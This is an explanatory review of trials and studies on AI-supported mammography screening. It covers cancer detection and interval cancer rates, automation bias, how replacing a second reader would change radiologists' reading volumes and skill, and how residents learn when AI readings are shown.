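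The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, since AI would save so much work. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore stayed within the 20% limit, making it statistically "non-inferior", but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. A press release carried by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presents the 12% as an established reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women. That is one fewer interval cancer for roughly every 4,800 women screened, and it could easily be due to chance.

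The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and about two thirds of it came from the additional cancers that radiologists found at screening, rather than from the drop in interval cancers. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity with AI was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

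In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each group, so many of the 65 extra cancers probably had counterparts in the other group that had not yet been found. Finding such cancers early may spare women harsher treatment, or even save lives. It may also lead to overdiagnosis, in which women are diagnosed with and treated for cancers that would never have caused harm.

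The types of cancer found suggest that overdiagnosis is not the main explanation for the extra detections. Radiologists using AI found 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and 23 more in situ cancers. They did not find more of the lowest-grade DCIS, the kind least likely to become dangerous. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considered this a sign of genuine benefit. The next screening rounds should provide a better test, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find.

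### Did the MASAI radiologists follow the AI too readily?

The radiologists often overruled the software. They were told to recall nearly all the women with the very highest scores, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The rate of false alarms did not change, so Lång and colleagues conclude that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias.

That conclusion covers only one kind of error. A radiologist who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers without raising more false alarms. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 208 cancers among the 2,875 examinations with a score of 10 (one in 14), but only six among the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7 (about one in 5,000). Each low-scored examination had only one reader, who knew the score. The interval cancer rate for the whole group is reassuring, but it could include a rise among women with low scores, offset by a fall among women with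 high ones.

The radiologists may have changed how they used the AI during the trial. In the first 80,000 women, they found 20% more cancers with it, compared with 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it more as they learned which recalled women had cancer. Subtracting the earlier figures from the final ones gives 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without for the last 26,000 or so women. The gap is much wider than before, but it is based on about 150 cancers, so chance could explain the change.

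### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to open it in ordinary software or in a viewer with AI. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

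The AI, made by Vara, tagged 57% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but displayed a warning only if the radiologist had first judged the examination normal. The researchers called this warning the safety net.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
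| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The study's main result, 17.6% more cancers detected with no more recalls, depends on a statistical adjustment for how radiologists used the AI viewer. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. One reason was that the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, cancer was more common among the examinations read without AI. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to account for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read each examination.

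PRAIM tested the new method with simulations and several alternative analyses, and the result held up. But a tag with two values is a crude measure of difficulty. Radiologists may also have preferred the old viewer for the most worrying of the untagged examinations, and the adjustment would not fully correct for that. Some of the study's authors worked for Vara. PRAIM shows that many radiologists can use AI without an obvious loss of accuracy, but its estimate of the benefit is less trustworthy than MASAI's.

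More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Early CAD had also seemed to find more DCIS without finding more invasive cancer.

The safety net's warnings were far more precise than early CAD's marks. Radiologists saw a warning on 2,233 examinations and changed their minds on 1,077, and 204 of these women had cancer. That is about 11 warnings for each cancer, compared with thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found with early CAD. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose warnings the radiologists rejected had cancer.

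The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among women whose examinations had this tag, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the other group, where nobody saw the tag while reading in the AI viewer. The rate with AI was a little over half the rate without it. Radiologists also read the tagged examinations faster, in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning. Perhaps the tag reassured them, but reassured readers would not be expected to recall more women, and the share of tagged women recalled was slightly larger in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%). The difference in cancers found may be due to chance, since there were only 45 in total.

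### AI as an independent reader in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, which included 55,581 women. Two radiologists and Insight MMG, an AI system from the company Lunit, read every mammogram independently, and the radiologists did not see the AI's opinion until they had given their own. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the case with the AI's scores and marks in view and decided whether to recall the woman.

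The AI did not replace any readers, but because all three opinions were recorded, the researchers could calculate what would have happened with fewer readers.

| First-stage readers | Flagged for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

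One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with slightly fewer recalls. The AI alone found almost as many cancers as the two radiologists and led to about half as many recalls. The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had not.

In the discussions, radiologists recalled only 87 (4.6%) of the 1,898 women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 40% of the women flagged by a radiologist. Yet 22% of those 87 women had cancer, compared with 15% of the others recalled. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists leaned towards "no recall" because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing. If so, their colleagues' opinions influenced them more than the AI's flag did, and they may have dismissed some real cancers. In a programme with only one human reader, they might recall more of these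 women, because only one colleague would have seen nothing.

Lunit paid part of the study's costs. The study has no figures yet for interval cancers, so it compares how many cancers each combination found but doesn't show how many all of them missed.

### Danish simulations and live use

Researchers in southern Denmark used past mammograms to estimate what would happen if AI took over part of the reading. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* describes their analysis of more than 249,000 examinations:

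| AI's role | Change in readings | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the first reader | −48.8% | Cancer detection maintained |
| Replaces the second reader | −48.7% | Sensitivity down 1.5%, recalls down 2.2% |
| Decides the clearest cases alone, leaving the rest to radiologists | −49.7% | Cancer detection slightly higher |

As in other simulations, the radiologists had made their decisions without the AI. The researchers mention that automation bias could be a problem in real use.

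According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, when AI was used in live screening in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. The women were not randomised, so other changes in the programme may have contributed to these results.

### American studies

Most of the European studies compared AI with double reading. In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads alone, the evidence is weaker and more mixed.

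Emily Ambinder's team at Johns Hopkins compared 21,630 women screened in 2022 and 2023, before AI was introduced, with 24,520 screened with AI in 2024 and 2025. The team used tomosynthesis images and a slightly later version of the software used in MASAI. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that the detection rate rose from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate rose from 12.3% to 12.8%, but neither change was statistically significant.

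The AI may still have had an effect. The two detection rates are based on about 145 and 171 cancers, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a 17% fall to a 30% rise. An improvement as large as MASAI's is just within that range.

The Johns Hopkins radiologists seem to have kept examining the mammograms for themselves. They recalled 8.5% of the women whom the AI rated as low risk, and eight of these women had cancer. In total, they found 15 cancers that the AI had not correctly marked. The number of such cancers they missed is unknown.

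A larger American study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists reports a clear benefit for the less specialised readers. Its lead author works for DeepHealth, which makes the AI. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before using the AI system and 4.99 with it. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, which is about 11 more recalls for each additional cancer. Fenton's team had estimated 157 more recalls per additional cancer for early CAD. Breast specialists did not improve significantly, and with AI they found 4.76 cancers per 1,000, about the same as the general radiologists.

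But the system also had a breast specialist review any examination that the AI flagged as suspicious if the radiologist did not recall the woman. Some of the general radiologists' improvement may therefore be due to the specialists. The researchers acknowledge that knowing about this review may also have affected how often the radiologists recalled women. The study had no data on interval cancers.

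### Newer trials

Britain is preparing a trial, EDITH, that is much larger than MASAI. It will include 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether AI can replace the second reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). In November 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists published *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, which welcomed the news that EDITH would begin recruiting.

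Another randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, reported in December 2026, but it tested a different use of AI. The software selected women whose mammograms had been negative but whose risk of cancer seemed high, and some of them then had an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of what the researchers called "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. The result is important for screening but provides little evidence about how AI affects mammogram readers.

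### Why these results look better than early CAD's

The most obvious reason is better software. In Stockholm, the AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two experienced radiologists, whereas early CAD mostly produced false marks for radiologists to dismiss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are low partly because the researchers counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later.

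Software that performs well on past mammograms may not work as well in a new clinic. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, they had to adjust its threshold for the new images.

Programmes have also found better ways to use the software. Early CAD marked most examinations, usually more than once. In MASAI, only the examinations with the highest scores, about 30% of the total, could have marks, and PRAIM's radiologists saw a warning on fewer than 1% of examinations in the AI group. Triage also let MASAI's second readers concentrate on a group in which one woman in 14 had cancer, and all the readers knew from the score that these examinations deserved extra care.

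Double reading affects the comparison in two ways. A programme with two readers can benefit from AI even if the AI finds no more cancers, because it can save much of the second reader's time. American radiologists had no second reader to replace, so early CAD had to improve their accuracy to be worth having. Radiologists in double-reading programmes can also reject the software's false alarms at meetings, as they did with most of them in Stockholm.

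Two readers should, however, be harder to outperform than one at finding cancers. In the English trial, a single reader with early CAD only matched two readers and recalled more women, while MASAI's radiologists found 29% more cancers than double reading with a similar number of false alarms.

European readers may have had more cancers left to find because they recall so few women. The recall rate without AI was 1.9% in Sweden's MASAI trial and 12.3% at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. A reader who recalls very few women dismisses more faint signs of cancer, and a good AI warning can lead the reader to reconsider some of them. This might help explain why similar software seemed to help more in MASAI than at Johns Hopkins, though the Johns Hopkins study was too small to establish that it did.

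None of the trials can separate these explanations. MASAI introduced three changes together: a different number of readers, scores and marks for them to see, and an instruction to recall nearly all the highest-scoring women. Researchers would have to test these changes separately to find out which mattered most.

### What happened to the readers' own skill

The trials compare ways of running a screening programme, and their protocols do not test how radiologists read alone after a period of using AI. MASAI's planned outcomes were interval cancers, cancers found, recalls, workload, accuracy and cost. PRAIM recorded cancers, recalls and reading times, and ScreenTrustCAD counted how many women reached each stage from first reading to diagnosis.

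MASAI's control group provides some evidence about skill, because the same radiologists read its mammograms without AI throughout the trial. They found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, which matches the programme's rate when the researchers planned the trial. If using AI in half their sessions had quickly damaged their skill, this rate should have fallen. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 5.6, so a 10% fall could have gone unnoticed. The rate also reflects the combined work of two readers and their consensus meetings, not the skill of individuals. These radiologists still had plenty of practice without AI, and a radiologist who reads every mammogram with AI might do worse.

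Because the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, if their skill had declined during the trial, they would have found fewer cancers in the group without AI, and the AI would have looked more helpful than it was. The stable detection rate suggests that this was not a large problem in MASAI, but it could become one in a longer trial with the same design.

The radiologists had also learned to read mammograms long before they used this kind of AI. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience. The Stockholm radiologists had a median of 17 years, and the American general radiologists 19. Their results may not apply to people who learn to read mammograms with AI from the beginning.

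The studies' short duration is another limitation. MASAI recruited women for 20 months, and ScreenTrustCAD for 14. MASAI's two years of follow-up tracked the women's cancers, not the radiologists' skill. Eisemann and colleagues say PRAIM covered an early learning phase and that radiologists may use the AI differently as they become familiar with it. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could encourage radiologists to rely too much on the AI, increasing harmful automation bias over time.

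Screening programmes will still sometimes need radiologists who can read without AI. In MASAI, the software failed to score 368 examinations, about one in 144, and radiologists read those without it. They could do so easily because they were still reading without AI every week.

Records like PRAIM's could also help researchers track skill, as could the provisional decisions that programmes could store when readers search before seeing the marks. Each year, researchers could check what share of the cancers that trigger the safety net radiologists had already recognised themselves. A steady fall would be a warning sign, provided that the software's threshold and the mix of cancers stayed the same. This share would not be a pure measure of unaided reading, because radiologists can infer from the missing "normal" tag that the AI has not ruled out cancer. ScreenTrustCAD's first readings are a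 better measure of unaided reading because the radiologists gave their opinions without seeing any AI output.

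## How many mammograms each radiologist reads when AI replaces a second reader

When AI replaces one of two readers, radiologists do about half as many readings in total. Even in the MASAI trial, which kept a second reader for the mammograms that AI scored as highest risk, radiologists did 44% fewer readings. How much practice each radiologist loses depends on how many of them share the remaining work.

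### An example with 100,000 women

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and has 20 radiologists. Two of them read each mammogram, so each radiologist reads 10,000 mammograms a year. If AI replaces one of the two readers and all 20 radiologists stay, each reads 5,000. If the programme keeps only 10 radiologists, each still reads 10,000.

Arbitration adds to these numbers, because radiologists disagree with AI more often than with each other. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* estimates that using AI as one of the readers would raise the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%. Arbitration might take up to four times as long as an ordinary reading. The table uses these figures, with one arbiter per case. Its last column counts each arbitration as four readings.

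| | Radiologists | Readings each | Arbitrations each | Total work each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 20 | 10,000 | 165 | 10,660 |
| One reader and AI | 20 | 5,000 | 615 | 7,460 |
| One reader and AI | 14 | 7,143 | 879 | 10,657 |
| One reader and AI | 10 | 10,000 | 1,230 | 14,920 |

Halving the staff would therefore give each remaining radiologist 40% more work. To keep the workload per radiologist the same, the programme would need about 14 radiologists, each doing about 7,100 readings. A simulation in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found a similar saving. Ordinary readings fell by 46% and arbitration readings rose by 60%. If each arbitration reading takes as long as five ordinary ones, total reading time fell by 32%.

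If the programme keeps all 20 radiologists, they will each get less practice and may lose skill. If it keeps only ten, they will get as much practice as before, but a long software failure would require each of them to read at a rate of 20,000 mammograms a year to restore double reading.

### Reading is a small part of the job

Few hospitals could halve their staff, because breast radiologists spend most of their time on other work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway for *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*. In 2024, 95 radiologists double-read 247,122 examinations, or about 5,200 readings each. At one minute per reading, this took 9% of their working time, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5%.

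Hovda and colleagues calculated that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more of the radiologists' time than the AI saved.

Norwegian hospitals would still need most of these radiologists to examine recalled women and patients with symptoms. If all 95 kept reading screening mammograms, each would do about 2,600 readings a year. Half of them could instead give up screening and keep their other breast work, leaving the rest with about 5,200 readings each. That would protect the skill of those who continued, but the others would get no practice at screening.

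The effect would also vary between centres. One centre had ten radiologist positions for 20,598 examinations, and another had two for 15,935. If AI replaced one of the two readers, readings per position would fall from about 4,100 to 2,100 at the first centre and from about 15,900 to 8,000 at the second.

### Minimum numbers of readings

Screening programmes already try to make sure that readers get enough practice, but their minimums differ about tenfold.

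| | Readings a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| England | At least 5,000, including 4,000 screening cases and 1,500 first readings | Originally expert opinion |
| European guidelines | 3,500 to 11,000 | Evidence of very low certainty |
| United States | At least 480 on average (960 in two years) | Federal regulation, which cites no evidence for the number |

The English figures come from *Breast screening*, although the same guidance elsewhere gives a minimum of 1,000 first readings. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) notes that the 5,000 requirement dates from the start of the programme and was based on expert opinion. The European Commission's recommendation of its range is only conditional.

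The European and English minimums matter more here than the American one, because American screening normally has no second reader for AI to replace. Under the American rule in eCFR's *Quality standards*, a radiologist who reads fewer mammograms than the minimum must read up to 240 under supervision before working independently again. American radiologists read an average of 1,777 screening mammograms a year, according to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*. In 2011 the researcher Diana Buist proposed raising the minimum to 1,000 or 1,500 (Kaiser Permanente Washington, 2011).

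In the example, 20 radiologists doing 5,000 readings each would just meet the English minimum. In practice, the median English radiologist read about 5,500 screening mammograms a year between 2014 and 2017, and only a quarter read more than about 7,000. If AI halved everyone's readings, these figures would fall to about 2,750 and 3,500, leaving more than three quarters of radiologists below the required 4,000 screening cases. The average Norwegian radiologist, at 2,600, would be below the European range.

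None of the three sets of rules has a separate minimum for reading with AI. The American regulation still had none in July 2026. In Europe, a separate minimum may not have seemed urgent because most programmes have not yet decided to let AI replace a reader. English guidance requires two human readers and would have to change before AI could replace one. The European guidelines advise against using one reader with AI. Danish health authorities have recommended replacing the first reader with AI if further research supports it, according to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*.

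A programme that replaces second readers with AI will have to lower its minimum number of readings per radiologist, use fewer readers, or count other work towards the total. England already lets readers count up to 1,000 mammograms of women with symptoms. The programme would also have to decide how to count readings done with AI marks showing. If radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the AI's output, all 5,000 remaining readings in the example are unaided. These might preserve skill better than 10,000 readings with the marks showing, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

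### Does reading more improve accuracy?

Radiologists who read more mammograms tend to raise fewer false alarms, but the evidence that they find more cancers is much weaker. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* covers 759 English readers and 6.1 million women. The researchers counted only decisions made as first reader, since second readers could often see the first opinion. They then estimated average results for readers with different workloads:

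| Mammograms read a year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

The recall rate continued to fall, to 3.8% at 15,000 mammograms a year. If volume alone caused the difference, radiologists who went from 10,000 readings to 5,000 would recall eight more women per 1,000, or 800 more a year in the example. Arbitration would stop some of these recalls.

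The English researchers could not calculate sensitivity because they had no data on interval cancers. Solveig Roth Hoff's team did calculate it, in a Norwegian study of almost 2.4 million readings by 121 radiologists. RSNA's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography* reports that the false-positive rate fell from 5.3% at 100 readings a year to 4% at 4,000. Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 90% up to 10,000 readings and then declined, which Hoff attributes to fatigue. Her team considered 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year the best range. Radiologists who now read more than 10,000 a year might become more accurate if AI took over some of their work.

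In both countries, the radiologists read different women's mammograms, so some may have had easier cases. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, by contrast, all 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who routinely read mammograms had a specificity of 66%, compared with 56% for the seven who did not. The two groups' sensitivity was almost identical, at 85% and 84%.

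Other research is less consistent. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between volume and sensitivity, five in which sensitivity rose with volume, and one in which the relationship was curved. For specificity, five studies found no link, five found that it rose with volume, one found a curved relationship, and one found that it fell. Many of these studies had few readers, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Two earlier British studies of 37 readers each also had conflicting results. High-volume readers had lower recall rates in the East Midlands, but volume made no difference in Scotland.

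It is also unclear where the benefit of reading more mammograms levels off. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* reports that a minimum of 3,000 readings has the biggest effect on accuracy. If that is right, a fall from 10,000 to 5,000 a year would do little harm, less than a fall from 5,200 to 2,600 would. But in the English data, the recall rate changed by about the same amount for each extra 1,000 mammograms a year, across volumes from 2,000 to 15,000.

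### Do better readers simply read more?

Reading volume may not cause these differences. The English researchers point out that services may give more work to readers who are already accurate. People who read more also tend to have longer sessions, and there is some evidence that specificity improves during a session. If session length explains the differences, a radiologist could read half as many mammograms a year without losing accuracy, as long as the sessions stayed long.

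Experience also complicates the comparison, because the English study had no information on how long each person had been reading mammograms. In Norway, the false-positive rate was 6.7% among radiologists with 500 total readings during the study and 3.6% among those with 20,000. If yearly readings fell from 10,000 to 5,000, a radiologist with hundreds of thousands of past readings would keep that experience, but a new radiologist would take four years instead of two to reach 20,000.

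All these studies compare radiologists who read many mammograms with those who read few. To measure the effect of AI halving a radiologist's workload, researchers would need to follow the same radiologists before and after the change, along with others whose workload stayed the same. On current evidence, the most plausible harm from lower volume is a modest rise in false alarms. A loss of sensitivity is possible but poorly supported.

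### Losing a colleague's second opinion

A second human reader also shows the first what they missed. In England, the second reader caught between 0.5 and 1 cancer per 1,000 women that the first reader had not recalled. The rate was lowest for first readers who read the most mammograms, perhaps because they missed less or because colleagues were reluctant to overrule them. Someone who reads 10,000 mammograms a year, half of them as first reader, would learn of about three missed cancers a year this way. That is not many, but most other missed cancers are discovered only months or years later.

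AI could provide more of this feedback than a colleague does. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which one reader with AI found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. But radiologists will learn from the AI's findings only if the arbiter accepts them and someone tells the first reader.

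Arbiters often reject the AI's correct findings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes 93 women with cancer whom the AI flagged but human arbiters did not recall. The arbiters sometimes had good reason. Of the 84 women whose cancer location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 and only the cancer in another 24.

Of the 93 cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening round. In a real programme, arbiters would learn about the AI's false alarms long before they learned that it had been right about these 80 women, which could lead them to distrust it too much.

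A colleague can also explain what they saw. Hoff describes how less experienced radiologists learn in consensus meetings by discussing their findings with more experienced ones. English guidance suggests pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones and using panel meetings for teaching. When AI replaces the second reader, this pairing is impossible, and the first reader may not take part in any discussion if a single arbiter settles disagreements.

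The extra arbitration will not give everyone more practice either, because in England a single arbiter must work at consultant level and ideally have at least two years' experience in breast screening. If only five of the 20 radiologists in the example were qualified, each would arbitrate about 2,460 cases a year and the other 15 would arbitrate none. Those five would get a lot of practice with difficult mammograms, but they would usually know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed about each one.

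In Denmark, the more experienced radiologist usually reads second, and *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* found that second readers were more accurate than first readers. Replacing the second reader with AI therefore removes the person best able to catch a junior colleague's mistakes. Replacing the first reader instead keeps the experts, but junior radiologists lose the readings that give them experience.

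Reading fewer mammograms makes it harder to tell whether a radiologist is getting worse. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that an American radiologist needs to read 2,770 screening mammograms a year for an assessor to be confident that their performance is adequate. In the practice it examined, one year's data was always enough to judge the recall rate but not the cancer detection rate. Readers in England also monitor how many cancers they miss that the other reader catches. If AI replaces the other reader, that number will depend on the software's threshold, so a programme could not compare it directly with the radiologist's record from before the change.

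## Radiology trainees who learn with AI readings in view

Experienced radiologists may lose skill if they read fewer mammograms, but residents starting now have yet to acquire that skill and may rarely read a mammogram without AI. If they never learn to read well alone, a before-and-after comparison would not reveal it, because their unaided performance would not have declined. Researchers would have to compare them with residents who trained without the software.

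### What a resident practises

Residents learn mostly by reading real cases under supervision. For each case, the resident:

1. searches the images alone;
2. judges whether anything looks suspicious;
3. commits to an opinion, usually in a preliminary report;
4. goes over the report with a senior radiologist, who corrects it.

Residents repeat this over many cases. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students’ interpretation of hip fracture*, point out that seniors have limited time for the last step, so some residents learn much more than others.

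Committing to an opinion matters because residents can learn from their mistakes. He, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tool and Trainer?* that a wrong answer shows learners the limits of the rule they used to reach it. If an AI reading is on the screen from the start, the resident can go straight to the marked spot and adopt the software's score. The senior then corrects a mixture of the resident's judgement and the software's, and cannot tell from a correct report whether the resident would have found the cancer alone.

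An AI reading can also help trainees because it is available at once, even when no senior is free. It may help beginners most, because they don't yet know which features matter and so learn little from searching on their own, whereas a correct mark gives them a labelled example.

The AI's reading can be wrong. In the German PRAIM study, the great majority of the AI's safety-net warnings did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, so a resident who treated every such warning as a correction would usually learn the wrong lesson. To learn from a disagreement with the AI, the resident needs a senior's opinion or the result of further tests.

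### How residents read with the aid

In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014), Jung, Kang and colleagues tested early CAD on 13 residents and seven breast radiologists. Everyone read 100 cases, 30 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without, at least a week apart.

| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD | Minutes without CAD | Minutes with CAD |
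|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists (7) | 81.1% | 84.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 112 | 94 |
| Residents with some breast training (7) | 75.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 69.2% | 127 | 90 |
| Residents with none (6) | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 70.0% | 146 | 133 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Still, the residents without breast training found no more cancers with CAD than without it and raised more false alarms, which would be expected if they could not yet tell correct marks from false ones. The residents with some training read each case about 22 seconds faster with CAD. That is useful in a clinic, but they may have saved some of the time by searching less.

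Deep-learning AI seems to help residents more than more senior radiologists. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior residents. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could have been chance. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, four residents found 77% of fractures with AI and 58% without, and the most experienced of them gained little.

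In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked residents why they changed their minds. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging gave each breast in 112 examinations a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the images again, along with their first answers and the AI's output. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings and changed only their confidence rating in another 325.

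| Reason given | Changed the category | Changed confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| AI showed something they had overlooked | 79 | 18 |
| Trusted AI over their first judgement | 70 | 271 |
| Other or unclear | 67 | 36 |

A resident who overlooked something and then sees it on the image has probably learned from it, but one who defers to the software may have learned nothing. Deference was by far the most common reason residents changed only their confidence.

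Of the 216 new categories, 131 were closer to the opinion of two expert radiologists and 80 were further from it. Exact agreement with the experts barely rose, from 46.6% to 47.6%, while the share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70% to 81%. The residents improved on the most important cases. Of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious, they rated 72% as suspicious without AI and 82% with it. But they might have become more accurate and confident on a second look even without AI, and the study had no comparison group to test this.

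The experiments with experienced and inexperienced radiologists suggest that wrong advice can do much more damage early in training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was either reasonable or wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

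Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI gave a reasonable estimate and 45.3% when it gave a wrong one. In cancer cases, the figures were 92% and 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years did almost equally well with reasonable and wrong estimates, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They also noticed the wrong estimates, and their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 to 1, while the junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3.

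The experiment is weak evidence that residents should finish a breast imaging rotation before they use AI. All the senior residents had completed one, but they also had years more general training. In addition, no participant had to search an image, and, as in Dratsch's experiment, no group worked without advice.

### Tests with the software off

None of these studies measured learning, which requires a later test without AI. *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* separates learning from assistance. Its 26 readers had an accuracy of 68.0% before they studied 3,000 practice cases, 71.2% afterwards, and 75.8% when they also had AI. The further gain of nearly five percentage points with AI would presumably disappear without it.

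To find out whether AI improves learning, researchers have to train one group with it and a similar group without it, then test both unaided. No randomised trial of this kind is known for mammography, but there are several for other images.

The largest study, by He and colleagues, tested 576 medical trainees in China who were new to radiology. All attended a one-hour lecture on diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. They then judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly.

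In the first experiment, some trainees saw the AI's reading of the ten workshop cases, which included an outline of the nodule, its measured features and a probability of cancer. In the second, one group trained without AI, then read the first 15 test scans with it and the last 15 without it.

Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026) taught 52 ultrasound residents to categorise thyroid nodules in a 90-minute session (*Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*). Half also saw the AI's readings of different views of the same nodule and discussed with the teacher why the readings sometimes disagreed. Cheng and colleagues had 30 medical students look for hip fractures on X-rays and gave half of them an extra session in which AI highlighted the fractures. Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) gave 79 dental students an hour's teaching on X-rays of tooth decay, with or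 without AI (*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*).

The table gives accuracy in the unaided tests.

| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| He and colleagues, AI for the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 77.8% |
| Fu and colleagues, immediately afterwards | 71.0% | 62.5% |
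| Fu and colleagues, four weeks later | 62.3% | 58.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues, a week after the AI session | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Alkattan and colleagues, one day later | 46.2% | 45.6% |

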